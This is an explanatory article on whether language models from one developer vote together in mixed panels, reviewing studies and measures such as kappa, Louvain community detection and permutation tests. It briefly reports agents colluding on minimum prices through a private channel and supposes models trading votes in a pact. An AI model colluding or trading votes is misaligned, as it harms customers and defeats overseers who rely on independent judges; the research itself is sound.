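# Do language models from the same developer vote together? Agreement blocs in mixed groups of models

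## What would count as a bloc among language models?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to write answers in ordinary language. Its developer is the company or laboratory that trains it. Anthropic trains the Claude models, OpenAI the GPT models, and Google the Gemini and Gemma models. Most developers offer several models at a time, and a line of related models, such as Gemma, is called a model family. Software increasingly puts the same question to several models and combines their answers into a single decision. A group that includes models from more than one developer is a mixed group.

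A bloc is a set of models that agree with each other more than with the rest of the group, beyond what chance predicts. Models from the same developer might form one, called a developer bloc if it has no other members. People who assemble mixed groups usually count on the members to make different mistakes. If two of three judges tend to err together, a majority vote gives much less protection against mistakes than it seems to.

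### From separate answers to one decision

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) studied mixed groups of three small models, each from a different developer: GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from Google and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. Each model first answered alone. One task was to estimate the number of plastic disks in a jar from a photograph, and another was to rate a machine-learning paper from 1 to 10.

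The researchers then put the three models in a simulated chat room and told them to deliberate and try to reach consensus. In each round every model spoke once, in random order, and the messages averaged seven words. Before each turn, a model received its first answer, its short reasoning for it, and everything the group had written so far. Discussion ended when all three agreed on a value, or after ten rounds. Each model then answered again in private, after being told that it could keep its first answer, take the agreed one or give any other.

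Discussion changed the models' answers. On the jars, the agreed value had a lower error than the average of the same three models' first estimates (0.164 against 0.195, as squared error on a log scale). On the papers, the private ratings given after discussion matched the agreed value exactly for 82 of the 100 submissions. Discussion among three copies of one model was not reliably better than averaging that model's separate answers on either task. However, the average of Gemini's separate estimates beat the mixed groups on the jars, and Claude's separate ratings beat them on the papers.

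Copies of one model are an extreme case. Two different models from one developer may have much less in common, but this design cannot measure how much less because each developer had only one seat. A developer bloc needs at least two models from the same developer and at least one from another developer.

Other designs vary what the models see and when they stop. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), each model reads a summary of only the previous round, which keeps the prompts short, and gives a probability for every possible answer instead of picking one. In the *SLMJury* (2026) debates, three models judge an answer as correct or incorrect. From the second round on, each model sees its own last verdict and those of its peers, and is asked to reflect, critique and refine. Debate stops at consensus or after five rounds. If there is still no consensus, the label chosen by at least two of the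 three judges wins, and if no label has two votes, the verdict is "undefined".

*SLMJury* also tests majority votes without debate, where the choice of judges matters for blocs. It draws each panel of three from five models, three from Microsoft's Phi family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Of the ten possible panels, one is all Phi and the other nine have two models from one developer and one from the other. In those nine, the two models from the same developer decide the verdict whenever they agree.

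### Panels, councils and teams

Panels of model judges are probably the clearest current use of voting among models. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent astrophysics and machine-learning papers and ran twelve AI reviewing systems on the papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash then decided by majority, without discussion, whether each review had caught each error. Of 4,084 verdicts, 93.5% were unanimous and 6.5% split two to one. Ambiguous splits and low-confidence verdicts went to a second stage, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, already a member of the panel, judged alone with access to the full paper. That stage reversed only 2.7% of the verdicts.

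Some groups don't vote. Microsoft's Model Council, an early-access feature of its Copilot assistant, sends the same question to GPT and Claude, keeps both reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge. Each council in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) had four models. They answered an eye-medicine case separately and ranked the answers with the models' names removed, and then a chair model wrote the final answer. Other groups are teams of agents, which are models that use tools and work for hours on a shared project. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had as many as 80 agents work on building one computer game.

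The usual argument for a panel is Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, a larger panel has a more reliable majority. For example, if three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if two of them always give the same answer, they decide the majority regardless of the third judge's answer, so the majority is right only 80% of the time.

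Independent judges also disagree a lot. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) shows that if each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is more likely to have at least one dissenter than a correct majority. Even the three independent judges above would split on 48% of questions, so a divided vote by itself isn't evidence of blocs.

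Near-unanimity doesn't show that judges are independent either. Zubeldia and colleagues report that 6.5% of verdicts were split. Three independent judges would produce that rate if each were right about 98% of the time, but so could less accurate judges that tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three things that pass for a coalition

In game theory, a coalition is a group whose members choose to join it. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models this as a hedonic game, in which each agent ranks the groups it could join only by who else is in them, regardless of how the agents outside are organised. Models can also end up on the same side without choosing to form a group. Anthropic's experiments include examples of both, but all the agents were Claude models, so the experiments illustrate the distinction without comparing developers.

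Agents can give similar answers without contact with each other. In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject, several agents in separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their code branches the same name.

Models can also come to agree while they interact. Agents playing rival sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit, matched one another's prices to the penny using only a public board of listings, with no direct channel between them. Models in a discussion can come to agree in a similar way, by reading their peers' messages and changing their answers.

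Much of what looks like persuasion between agents may come from an option being mentioned rather than from the argument for it. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) replayed 121 cases in which an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 had accepted a partner's proposal. Agents took the proposed action in 5.8% of replays without the proposal, 35.5% with the partner's full pitch, and 40.5% when the action was merely listed as an available option.

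An alliance is an explicit agreement between models to support each other. When Anthropic's researchers gave models acting as sellers a private channel, one of them wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round the sellers had agreed on minimum prices.

A vote count cannot separate these. Suppose five models vote on whether a city should close its main street to cars. A1, A2 and A3 come from one developer, B1 and B2 from another. The A models vote yes, the B models vote no, and the street closes. At least three histories fit that result:

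| Model | Answer alone, if the A models simply shared a view | Answer alone, if A1 persuaded A2 and A3 | Answer alone, if A1 made a pact with A2 and A3 | Final vote in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| A3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| B1 | no | no | no | no |
| B2 | no | no | no | no |

If the A models shared a view from the start, none of them changed its answer. Under persuasion, A2 and A3 read A1's point about road deaths and changed their minds. Under the pact, A1 promised to back them on the next question in return for their votes. The answers the models gave alone distinguish a shared view from the other two cases. Those answers are the same under persuasion and the pact, so the messages are needed to tell these two apart. A private answer after the vote, like the one Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues collected, would also help.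 A persuaded model should still answer yes, while a model that had traded its vote might go back to no.

Political scientists can't tell from a parliament's voting record alone why party members voted together. Owens (2003), in *Explaining Party Cohesion and Discipline in Democratic Legislatures*, separates cohesion, where members vote together because they want the same things, from discipline, where persuasion or coercion brings them into line. Cox and Poole, in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, make the related point that traditional measures of party voting rise both when parties press their members harder and when members' preferences become more alike. An agreement score for models has the same problem unless researchers also keep each model's first answer.

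Chance can also produce what looks like a bloc. If three models from one developer and two from another answered by coin toss, they would split exactly along developer lines in one vote out of sixteen on average. A claim about a bloc therefore needs many votes and a correction for chance agreement.

### When the researchers hand out the parties

Some studies have language models form political coalitions, and their results are easy to misread as evidence about developers. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election, using a separate version of one model, Google's Gemma 3, for each party. Each version was trained on its party's manifesto, with an extra step that rewarded the party line over neutral or opposing answers. Three parties then negotiated 22 policy areas over four rounds. The version for the largest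 party, N-VA, also played the broker who drafts the agreement.

N-VA had the most influence in all three runs, with 40.0% of what the researchers could trace in the final text, against 31.8% for CD&V and 28.2% for Open Vld. Every party ran on the same developer's model, so this result concerns manifestos, tuning and the broker's role, not differences between developers. The models also did not pick their partners, because the researchers chose the three parties that had governed together in reality.

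The underlying model did affect the drafts in one case. In early tests, an untuned Gemma acting as broker wrote drafts that favoured moderate parties, even though it had figures for each party's voting power. No other developer's model was tested as broker, so this preference could equally be specific to Gemma or common to language models in general.

Instructions can also change which agents form coalitions, even when the model stays the same. Le and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 play the companies and governments affected by the 2022 US export controls on semiconductors. By default, none of 77 coalitions linked an American actor with a Chinese one. When the prompt asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. To learn about developers from this kind of role-play, researchers would have to rotate different developers' models through the same roles and check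 whether the alliances depend on the model or the role.

For blocs that do come from the developer, four questions need evidence:

- Do models' views cluster by developer before any discussion?
- If they do, what causes it?
- Does interaction strengthen the clusters or dissolve them?
- Do the clusters decide outcomes?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Models from the same developer could start with similar positions and diverge as soon as they read a good argument from another developer's model. A bloc that holds for ten rounds does not change the outcome if the rest of the group already agrees with it.

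## How can a bloc be measured across rounds?

Suppose six models vote yes or no on 100 motions. A1 and A2 come from one developer, B1 and B2 from another, and C1 and C2 from a third. The models vote on each motion in five rounds. In round 1 they vote without seeing each other's votes, and from round 2 on they read what the others said in the previous round. To find developer blocs, researchers need to score how much each pair of models agrees and compare the scores of same-developer pairs with those of other pairs. They also need to know how often a difference as large as the one they find would arise by chance, and how the difference changes from round to round.

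### Agreement between two models

One way to measure a bloc is the share of motions on which two models vote the same way, but this share can be high just because both models often vote yes. If two models each vote yes on 80% of motions and their votes are unrelated, both vote yes on 64% of motions (0.8 × 0.8) and both vote no on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68% by chance.

Cohen's kappa is the standard correction:

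kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 80% of motions, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. For two models that each vote yes half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6.

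Real models differ in how often they give a particular verdict. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models judged 1,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1 cleared the poster in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 51% to 56%. In the first round, Gemini agreed with GPT on 53.6% of posts and with Claude on 53.0%. These raw rates can't show which pair is closer, because they include agreement by chance. Given how often each model cleared posters, GPT and Gemini would both do so by chance on about 43% of posts, compared with about 29% for Claude and Gemini. A full correction for chance also needs the shares of the other verdicts.

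Kappa can mislead on questions that have a right answer, because accurate judges often agree even if they have nothing else in common. If two judges each get 90% of four-option questions right, with unrelated mistakes and the right answer equally often in each position, they agree on about 81% of the questions. Random letters would match 25% of the time, so kappa is 0.75.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called CAPA for this case. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracies. For the two judges, chance agreement is the probability that both are right (0.9 × 0.9) plus the probability that both pick the same wrong option (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3), or about 81%. That equals their observed agreement, so CAPA is 0.

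CAPA can also use the probabilities that models assign to the options. If one model puts 51% on yes and another puts 49%, their votes are opposed even though their views are nearly identical. Cohen's kappa suits policy motions, which usually have no answer key. For panels that mark answers as correct or incorrect, a measure that corrects for accuracy is better, since otherwise two good judges from one developer could be mistaken for a bloc because both are usually right.

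### The developer gap

Six models make 15 pairs. Three of these pairs share a developer and twelve do not. The developer gap is the mean agreement of the first kind minus the mean agreement of the second:

developer gap = mean agreement within developers − mean agreement between developers

If pairs of models from the same developer agree on 80% of motions on average and pairs from different developers agree on 60%, the gap is 0.20. Researchers can compute the gap from raw agreement or from kappa. Reporting both is useful because a gap that vanishes under kappa comes from shared voting habits.

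The average also doesn't show which developers account for the gap. A1 and A2 might agree on every motion, B1 and B2 on 80%, and C1 and C2 on only 60%, no more than they agree with any other model. Mean agreement within developers is still 0.80, but only two of the three pairs resemble a bloc.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' votes from one round to the next. In each round, an agent casts a vote and then sends it, with a short message, to two peers of its choice. The score from one agent to another is the share of those messages after which the recipient's next vote matched the sender's. The researchers divide the mean score within groups by the mean score between groups. A ratio above 1 means that agents follow their own group more than other groups.

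This ratio mixes agreement with contact, because a pair that never exchanged a message counts as zero in the means. Suppose recipients match the sender half the time, whether or not they share its group, but agents write to every member of their own group and only half of the others. The means are then 0.50 and 0.25, and the ratio is 2, even though no recipient was more easily swayed by its own group. Choosing whom to talk to may well be part of how blocs work, but to measure agreement alone, a study should show every vote to every model.

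### Finding groups without the developers' names

The developer gap tests a grouping chosen in advance, so it would miss a bloc made up of, say, the three largest models, A1, B1 and C1. Researchers can use an agreement graph to search for blocs without choosing a grouping first. Each model is a point, and the link between two models is weighted by how often their votes match. A community detection algorithm then looks for sets of models with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. The algorithm doesn't use the developers' names, so if its groups match the developers, that is evidence that models from the same developer vote together.

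*Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the algorithm now usually called Louvain and applied it to the phone calls of 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile operator. The algorithm grouped customers using only their calls, yet in all but one of the 36 largest communities, more than 85% of the members spoke the same language. A search for developer blocs works the same way. It groups models by their votes, then checks whether the models in each group come from the same developer.

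Louvain looks for the grouping with the highest modularity:

Q = (1/2m) × the sum of [A(i,j) − k(i)k(j)/2m] over all i and j in the same group

Here A(i,j) is the weight of the link between models i and j, k(i) is the total weight of the links at model i, and m is the total weight of the links in the graph. The term k(i)k(j)/2m is the expected weight between i and j if each model kept its total link weight but spread it without regard to groups. Q is high when the links inside groups are heavier than expected.

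Each model starts in its own group. The algorithm takes the models one at a time and moves each into the neighbouring group that raises Q the most, if any does. It continues until no single move raises Q. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process, which can merge whole groups. The result can depend on the order in which it takes the models, though Blondel and colleagues saw little effect on Q in early tests.

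In a small group of models, Louvain can miss a real gap of 0.20 if its weights are raw agreement. For the six models with raw agreement of 0.80 within developers and 0.60 between them, its first pass finds exactly the three developer pairs. Its second pass then merges them all, because Q is −0.08 for three pairs and 0 for one big group. Every link is heavy, so the differences between links have little effect. If the models each vote yes half the time, the corresponding kappas are 0.6 and 0.2. With those as weights, the algorithm stops at the three developer pairs, where Q is about 0.10.

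The next step is to compare the groups that Louvain finds with the developers. Mutual information measures how much knowing a model's group tells you about its developer. Even random groups share some information with the developers, however, and Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, showed that this accidental part is largest when there are few items per group. Their adjusted mutual information (AMI) removes it:

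AMI = (mutual information − its expected value by chance) / (its maximum − its expected value by chance)

The maximum is an upper bound computed from how evenly each grouping divides the models. AMI is 1 when the two groupings are identical and averages 0 when they are random.

The correction is large for six models. Random pairings have, on average, half the maximum mutual information, so an uncorrected score of 0.50 would be no better than chance. After the correction, a pairing that matches no developer scores −0.25, one that matches a single developer scores 0.17, and a perfect match scores 1. No other scores are possible for three pairs, so AMI from a single group this small is very coarse.

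### Fifteen ways to pair six models

A permutation test measures how unusual a developer gap is. The researchers keep the votes fixed, shuffle the developers' names among the models, and recompute the gap for each shuffle. If developers have nothing to do with the votes, the real gap should be typical of the shuffled gaps. The p-value is the share of groupings, including the real one, with a gap at least as large as the real gap. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant.

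With many models there are too many groupings to try, so researchers draw a random sample. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

where m is now the number of shuffles and b is how many of them give a result at least as extreme as the real one. The added ones stand for the real arrangement. Without them p can be zero, which is impossible if the real arrangement is itself one of the candidates. Phipson and Smyth work in genetics, where this matters a great deal: with 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect.

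With six models in three pairs, no result can reach the 5% level, however strong the bloc, because there are too few possible groupings. There are 90 ways to assign three developers' names to six models, two models to each name. But swapping the names of two developers doesn't change which models are paired, so each grouping appears six times among the 90. That leaves 15 different groupings, and even if the real one has the largest gap, p is 1/15, or 6.7%.

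Adding more random shuffles doesn't help, because about one in fifteen reproduces the real pairing. Even with 1,000 shuffles, p stays near 6.7%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula above is exact when every shuffle gives a different grouping and none repeats the real one. For six models, it is easier to check all 15 possible pairings.

Adding motions doesn't lower the smallest possible p either, because the number of possible pairings depends on the number of models. Eight models can be grouped into four pairs in 105 ways, which brings the smallest possible p down to just under 1%. More motions do make each agreement score more precise. A score of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.09 with 20 motions and 0.04 with 100.

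Groups of unequal size allow more possible groupings. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) had ten models propose legal rules, argue for them and vote on them. Three came from Microsoft, two from Google, two from Meta, and one each from three other developers. Ten models can be divided into groups of these sizes in 12,600 ways. However, only five of the 45 pairs share a developer, so the mean within developers would be based on very few models.

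Researchers can repeat the experiment with the same six models and combine the p-values. Del Giudice and colleagues ran every configuration 50 times and used Fisher's method, which combines independent p-values into one. They added a second test on the ratio and two tests on AMI, then corrected for multiple tests with the Holm method, which requires the smallest of the four p-values to be below 5%/4, the next below 5%/3, and so on. They reported a split only if all four tests passed.

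That procedure works well for claims about labels, which researchers can reassign in each run, but less well for claims about developers. If A1 and A2 are alike for a reason unrelated to their developer, they will be alike in all 50 runs. Repeating the runs then gives strong evidence that these two models agree, but no evidence about other models from the same developer. Del Giudice and colleagues also used several copies of a single model per family, so any agreement within a family in their games is between copies of the same model.

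In *Structural balance in complex networks*, Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on networks of friendly and hostile links and concluded that findings for the same system depend on the measure and on the model of chance. The classic measure in that field allows for at most two opposing camps, so three mutually opposed developer blocs would count as unbalanced. The model of chance matters for votes too. If researchers shuffled each model's votes across motions, instead of shuffling the developers' names, the shuffled data would lose the agreement on easy motions, and almost any pair of models would look like allies by comparison. It is safest to choose the measure and the shuffle before looking at the data.

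### Following a bloc from round to round

A single vote on a single motion can only divide the models into yes and no, so researchers have to pool each round's votes on all 100 motions to build an agreement graph for that round. They can then compute the developer gap and the Louvain groups for each of the five rounds.

AMI can then compare the groups in one round with those in the next, instead of with the developers. A value near 1 means that the same models stay together. Vinh and colleagues also discuss the variation of information, a distance that is 0 for identical groupings and grows as they diverge. Its upper limit depends on the number of models, so it is poorly suited to comparing sets with different numbers of models. Both measures can be misleading once the models reach consensus. If all six end up in one group and stay there, the distance between rounds is 0, which looks as if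 a bloc has persisted perfectly, even though no separate bloc is left.

Hota and Jokinen tracked individual models instead. By "bloc" they mean the winning side of a vote, whoever is on it. For a game of T rounds, they define:

- coalition switch rate = number of times a model joins or leaves the winning side / (T − 1)
- bloc stability = number of rounds on the winning side, from the first round it joins / number of rounds from then to the end
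- vote persistence = 1 − number of times a model changes its vote / (T − 1)

For example, a model that is on the winning side in rounds 2, 3 and 5 of a five-round game joins, leaves and joins again, so its coalition switch rate is 3/4. Its bloc stability is also 3/4, because it was on the winning side in three of the four rounds from round 2, when it first joined.

None of these measures depends on which other models a model votes with. If A1 and A2 voted together in every round and lost every time, they would be a perfectly persistent developer bloc. Yet their coalition switch rate would be zero, and their bloc stability would be undefined because they never joined the winning side. By contrast, a model that always voted with the majority would have high bloc stability. A more direct measure of persistence is the number of pairs voting together in one round that do so again in the next.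 Researchers can compute this separately for pairs from the same developer and pairs from different developers.

The developer gap is probably the easiest measure to follow over time, provided that both of its parts are reported. Here are two ways in which the votes of the six models could develop:

| | Round 1 | Round 5 if the models reach consensus | Round 5 if the blocs harden |
|---|---|---|---|
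| Mean agreement within developers | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean agreement between developers | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Developer gap | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

Agreement between models from the same developer rose by the same amount in both cases, so this measure alone would make the blocs seem stronger in both. In the consensus case, however, the blocs dissolved because agreement between models from different developers rose much faster, from 0.60 to 0.93, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of agreement from 0.20 to 0.02.

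Some of the earlier division may remain. Agreement between developers was 0.93, so the gap could have been at most 0.07, and the observed gap of 0.02 is more than a quarter of that. Kappa doesn't help much here because it is unstable near consensus. If two models each vote yes on 97% of motions and agree on 94%, their kappa is slightly negative.

For questions with known answers, there is another way to express what the loss of independence costs. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, estimate how strongly the agents' successes and failures are correlated, and convert the correlation r into a number of effective independent voters. For three agents:

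effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2r)

Three agents count as three voters when their errors are unrelated (r = 0) and as one when they are always right or wrong together (r = 1). The formula is less suited to a group that contains a bloc. In the earlier panel, where two of the three judges always gave the same answer, the average correlation over the three pairs is 1/3. The formula therefore gives 1.8 effective voters, although the majority was no more reliable than a single judge.

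### Which controls does the design need?

A private first vote is the most important control because it shows how large the developer gap was before anyone spoke. Only the change after round 1 can be due to the discussion. A private vote at the end can expose both traded votes and models that merely gave in to the majority. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined whether an intermediate fact behind an agent's original answer could still be read from its internal states after it gave in to a majority. Among agents built on the small model Qwen3.5-4B that gave in at every round, the score for reading out that fact was 0.86 in round 1 and still 0.54 in round 3. The hidden answer isn't necessarily better, since in free debates the most common stated answer after one round was at least as accurate as the most common hidden one.

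Models also change their answers without seeing other agents' responses, so Batra and colleagues ran each debate a second time with those responses removed from the messages, for the same number of rounds. Each group was three copies of one model. Among groups that began divided, 94% to 99% were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% after twelve rounds without contact. At that point, the three debating agents amounted to 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, and the three agents without contact to 1.70 to 2.10.

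The same comparison works for blocs. If the developer gap falls from 0.20 to 0.02 when the models discuss their answers, and from 0.20 to 0.15 when they only answer again, discussion accounts for 0.13 of the fall. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues added an intermediate condition to their jar task, in which models saw each other's estimates but could not discuss them. This reduced errors, but less than discussion did. In a study of blocs, a similar condition would help separate the influence of other models' votes from that of their arguments.

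How models are shown earlier rounds can also affect the measurement. *Silent Dissent* first repeated every round word for word, but by round 3 agents had begun to reply "correct" or "identical" instead of giving an answer, so it replaced the transcripts with one-line summaries. A program that counts matching replies could easily count those replies as agreement.

Studies need a separate control for identity labels, the text that tells a model which family it and its peers belong to. Two models from one developer might side with each other because they think alike or because they can see each other's family names. Del Giudice and colleagues compared groups that saw no labels, true labels and shuffled labels, then repeated the labelled conditions with colours in place of family names. Shuffling the labels lets researchers check whether votes follow the label or the real model. In these games,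 the groups mostly followed the label.

Shuffling labels works best when the families are of equal size. With nine agents in families of four, three and two, giving every agent a false label means that all members of at least one family get the same label. The labels then partly coincide with the real families, which makes it hard to tell a split by label from a split by family.

The motions should cover several topics. If all 100 concern AI regulation, a developer gap might reflect a shared view on that subject and might disappear or reverse on taxes or medical ethics. The statistics should also treat each motion as a single unit, because later votes on a motion depend on earlier ones, so five rounds are not five independent pieces of evidence. Batra and colleagues handled this by drawing whole questions at random 2,000 times, keeping all the answers to a question together.

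Repeated runs are necessary because the same model can answer the same question differently. Hota and Jokinen ran their mixed group six times on each of four legal scenarios, which they acknowledge gives limited precision. Repeated private votes also show how often a model agrees with itself, which is a benchmark for its agreement with other models. If A1 gives the same vote twice on only 85% of motions, 80% agreement between A1 and A2 is almost as high as could be expected.

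## Do models from one developer share views before they talk?

Studies that question models one at a time, which is like taking a private vote before any discussion, suggest that models from one developer resemble each other somewhat more than they resemble other models. But the differences between developers are mostly small compared with what nearly all current models have in common, and two models from one developer can differ more than two from different developers.

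Some of these studies compare models' overall leanings, while others compare their answers question by question. Models form a bloc by voting the same way on particular questions, so a shared leaning is weaker evidence of a bloc than matching answers are.

### Shared leanings

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about subjects such as family, work and education. Each dilemma came with ten possible answers, which an OpenAI model had written to fit ten cultural regions, from Nordic Europe to Confucian Asia. Each model had to pick one answer without being told which region it was written to fit.

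For every model, the researchers worked out what share of its choices went to each region. They then measured how far apart two models were with a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

distance = ½ × the sum over the ten regions of [P log(P/Q) + Q log(Q/P)]

P and Q are the shares that the two models gave to a region. The distance is 0 if the two models have identical shares. Suppose one model picks the Nordic answer 20% of the time and spreads its other choices evenly. A second model that also spreads its other choices evenly is about 0.003 away if it picks the Nordic answer 23% of the time, and about 0.04 away if it picks it 32% of the time.

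| Pair | Same developer? | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | no | 0.0032 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 | yes | 0.0033 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 | yes | 0.0103 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 | yes | 0.0398 |

Rahman and Salam conclude that models cluster by developer. The two Llama models fit that well, but Phi-4 is as close to a model from another company as the Llama models are to each other. The two Claude models are twelve times as far apart as the Llama models. Their distance is between roughly 0.01 and 0.05, the range where models from different developers also begin to merge into larger groups.

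Even the close pairs might not vote together, because the distance ignores which dilemma each choice belongs to. If two models both give the Nordic answer 20% of the time and spread the rest evenly across the other answers, the distance between them is 0. But if their choices on individual dilemmas are unrelated, they will agree on only about 11% of the dilemmas.

In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) looked for lasting leanings in models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Each test item is a scene of two to four sentences with a blank, which the model must fill with one of five options. Bosnjakovic placed these options on a scale from 1 to 5 before questioning any model. Decoy blanks on unrelated matters make a model less likely to recognise what the item measures and adjust its answer.

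Differences between developers' models were statistically significant on most traits, but small. On a five-point scale, Gemini models deferred most to users who claimed status or expertise, averaging 1.93, and Claude models deferred least, averaging 1.59. On whether economic inequality is a moral crisis, Gemini averaged 4.03 and Claude 3.66. Both gaps are about a third of a point.

Bosnjakovic also split the variance in the answers into parts due to the developer, the item and a remainder. Across six traits, the developer accounted for between 0.5% and 4.0% of the variance, and the item for between 39% and 51%. With enough answers, even a very small difference becomes statistically significant. For siding with a user's false belief, the p-value was about one in a million, but the developer explained only 1.7% of the variance. The breakdown has no separate part for the individual model, so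 it can't support Bosnjakovic's suggestion that the developer often predicts behaviour better than a model's generation or size does.

Models can form blocs by developer even when the developer's share of the variance is small. Suppose all Claude models choose 1 on half of the questions and 5 on the other half, and all GPT models do the reverse. Both developers average 3, so the developer's share of the variance is zero, even though the two blocs disagree on every question. Researchers have to compare the answers to each question to detect blocs like these.

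### Agreement question by question

In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025), eighteen models from four developers graded 6,081 student answers from an introductory programming course as incorrect, almost correct or correct. Agreement was highest between models from the same developer. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and 0.68 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for the least similar pairs.

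The models formed six clusters. Five each contained only one developer's models: the GPT-5 models, most of the GPT-4 models, the Gemini models, the DeepSeek models and two Claude models. The sixth paired two outliers from different developers, GPT-4.1-nano and Claude Haiku 3.5. OpenAI's eight models fell into three clusters, so the groups reflect model generation and size as well as developer.

Models from the same developer differed in how strictly they graded. OpenAI's average grades ran from 0.29 for GPT-4.1-nano to 0.52 for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only seven of the 153 pairs of models showed no significant difference in strictness, and all seven paired models from different developers, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Models from one developer could thus differ in strictness and still tend to rank the students' answers in the same order.

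Models from different developers also agreed strongly. Jukiewicz compared each model's grades with the grade that most models gave, using an intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement. Twelve of the 18 models scored above 0.8, but none scored above 0.47 when compared with the human teachers, who graded more generously than every model. Each model's own grade counted towards the majority, which raises the scores for agreement with the majority a little, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

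Programming answers are often either right or wrong, so some of this agreement must come from skill. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), skill seems to matter more than the developer. The strongest models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu, gave the most similar answers to multiple-choice legal questions. Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet.

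Conflicts between values are a better test of shared views because they usually have no correct answer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers gave the requests to twelve models, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Another model then scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values.

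In the study, the models differed clearly by developer on most values. Claude models put ethical responsibility first more often, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok favoured efficiency. The differences between developers were not clear for business effectiveness, personal growth and wellbeing, or social equity and justice.

Models from the same developer also disagreed on many requests that brought two values into conflict. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers kept 26,295 requests on which the five OpenAI models strongly disagreed and 20,790 on which the five Claude models did. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, two models of the same generation, strongly disagreed on 9,245. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so these counts don't show how often the models disagree in ordinary use.

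*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models' written reasoning in games also clustered by developer. The paper compared numerical representations of the texts, so a shared writing style could explain some of the similarity even if the models made different choices.

### Compared with the spread among people

People who share a party offer a useful benchmark. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put the questions of Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, to 72 models and analysed the answers of 66. The comparison group was 184 members of the Swiss National Council who had answered the same questions. Respondents choose yes, rather yes, rather no or no, which count as 100, 75, 25 and 0. The agreement score is:

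agreement = 100 × (1 − mean squared difference / 100²)

Average agreement among 19 leading models, each from a different family, was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% among politicians from the same party. On a left–right scale, all 66 models fell in a narrow region to the left of the average parliamentarian, and they were less spread out than the members of four of the six parties.

These percentages make agreement look stronger than it is, because squaring shrinks moderate differences. Two people who answered "rather yes" and "rather no" to every question would still score 75% agreement. On the original scale, the typical difference is about 28 points between two models and 34 between two party colleagues, so the models were only somewhat closer to each other than party colleagues were.

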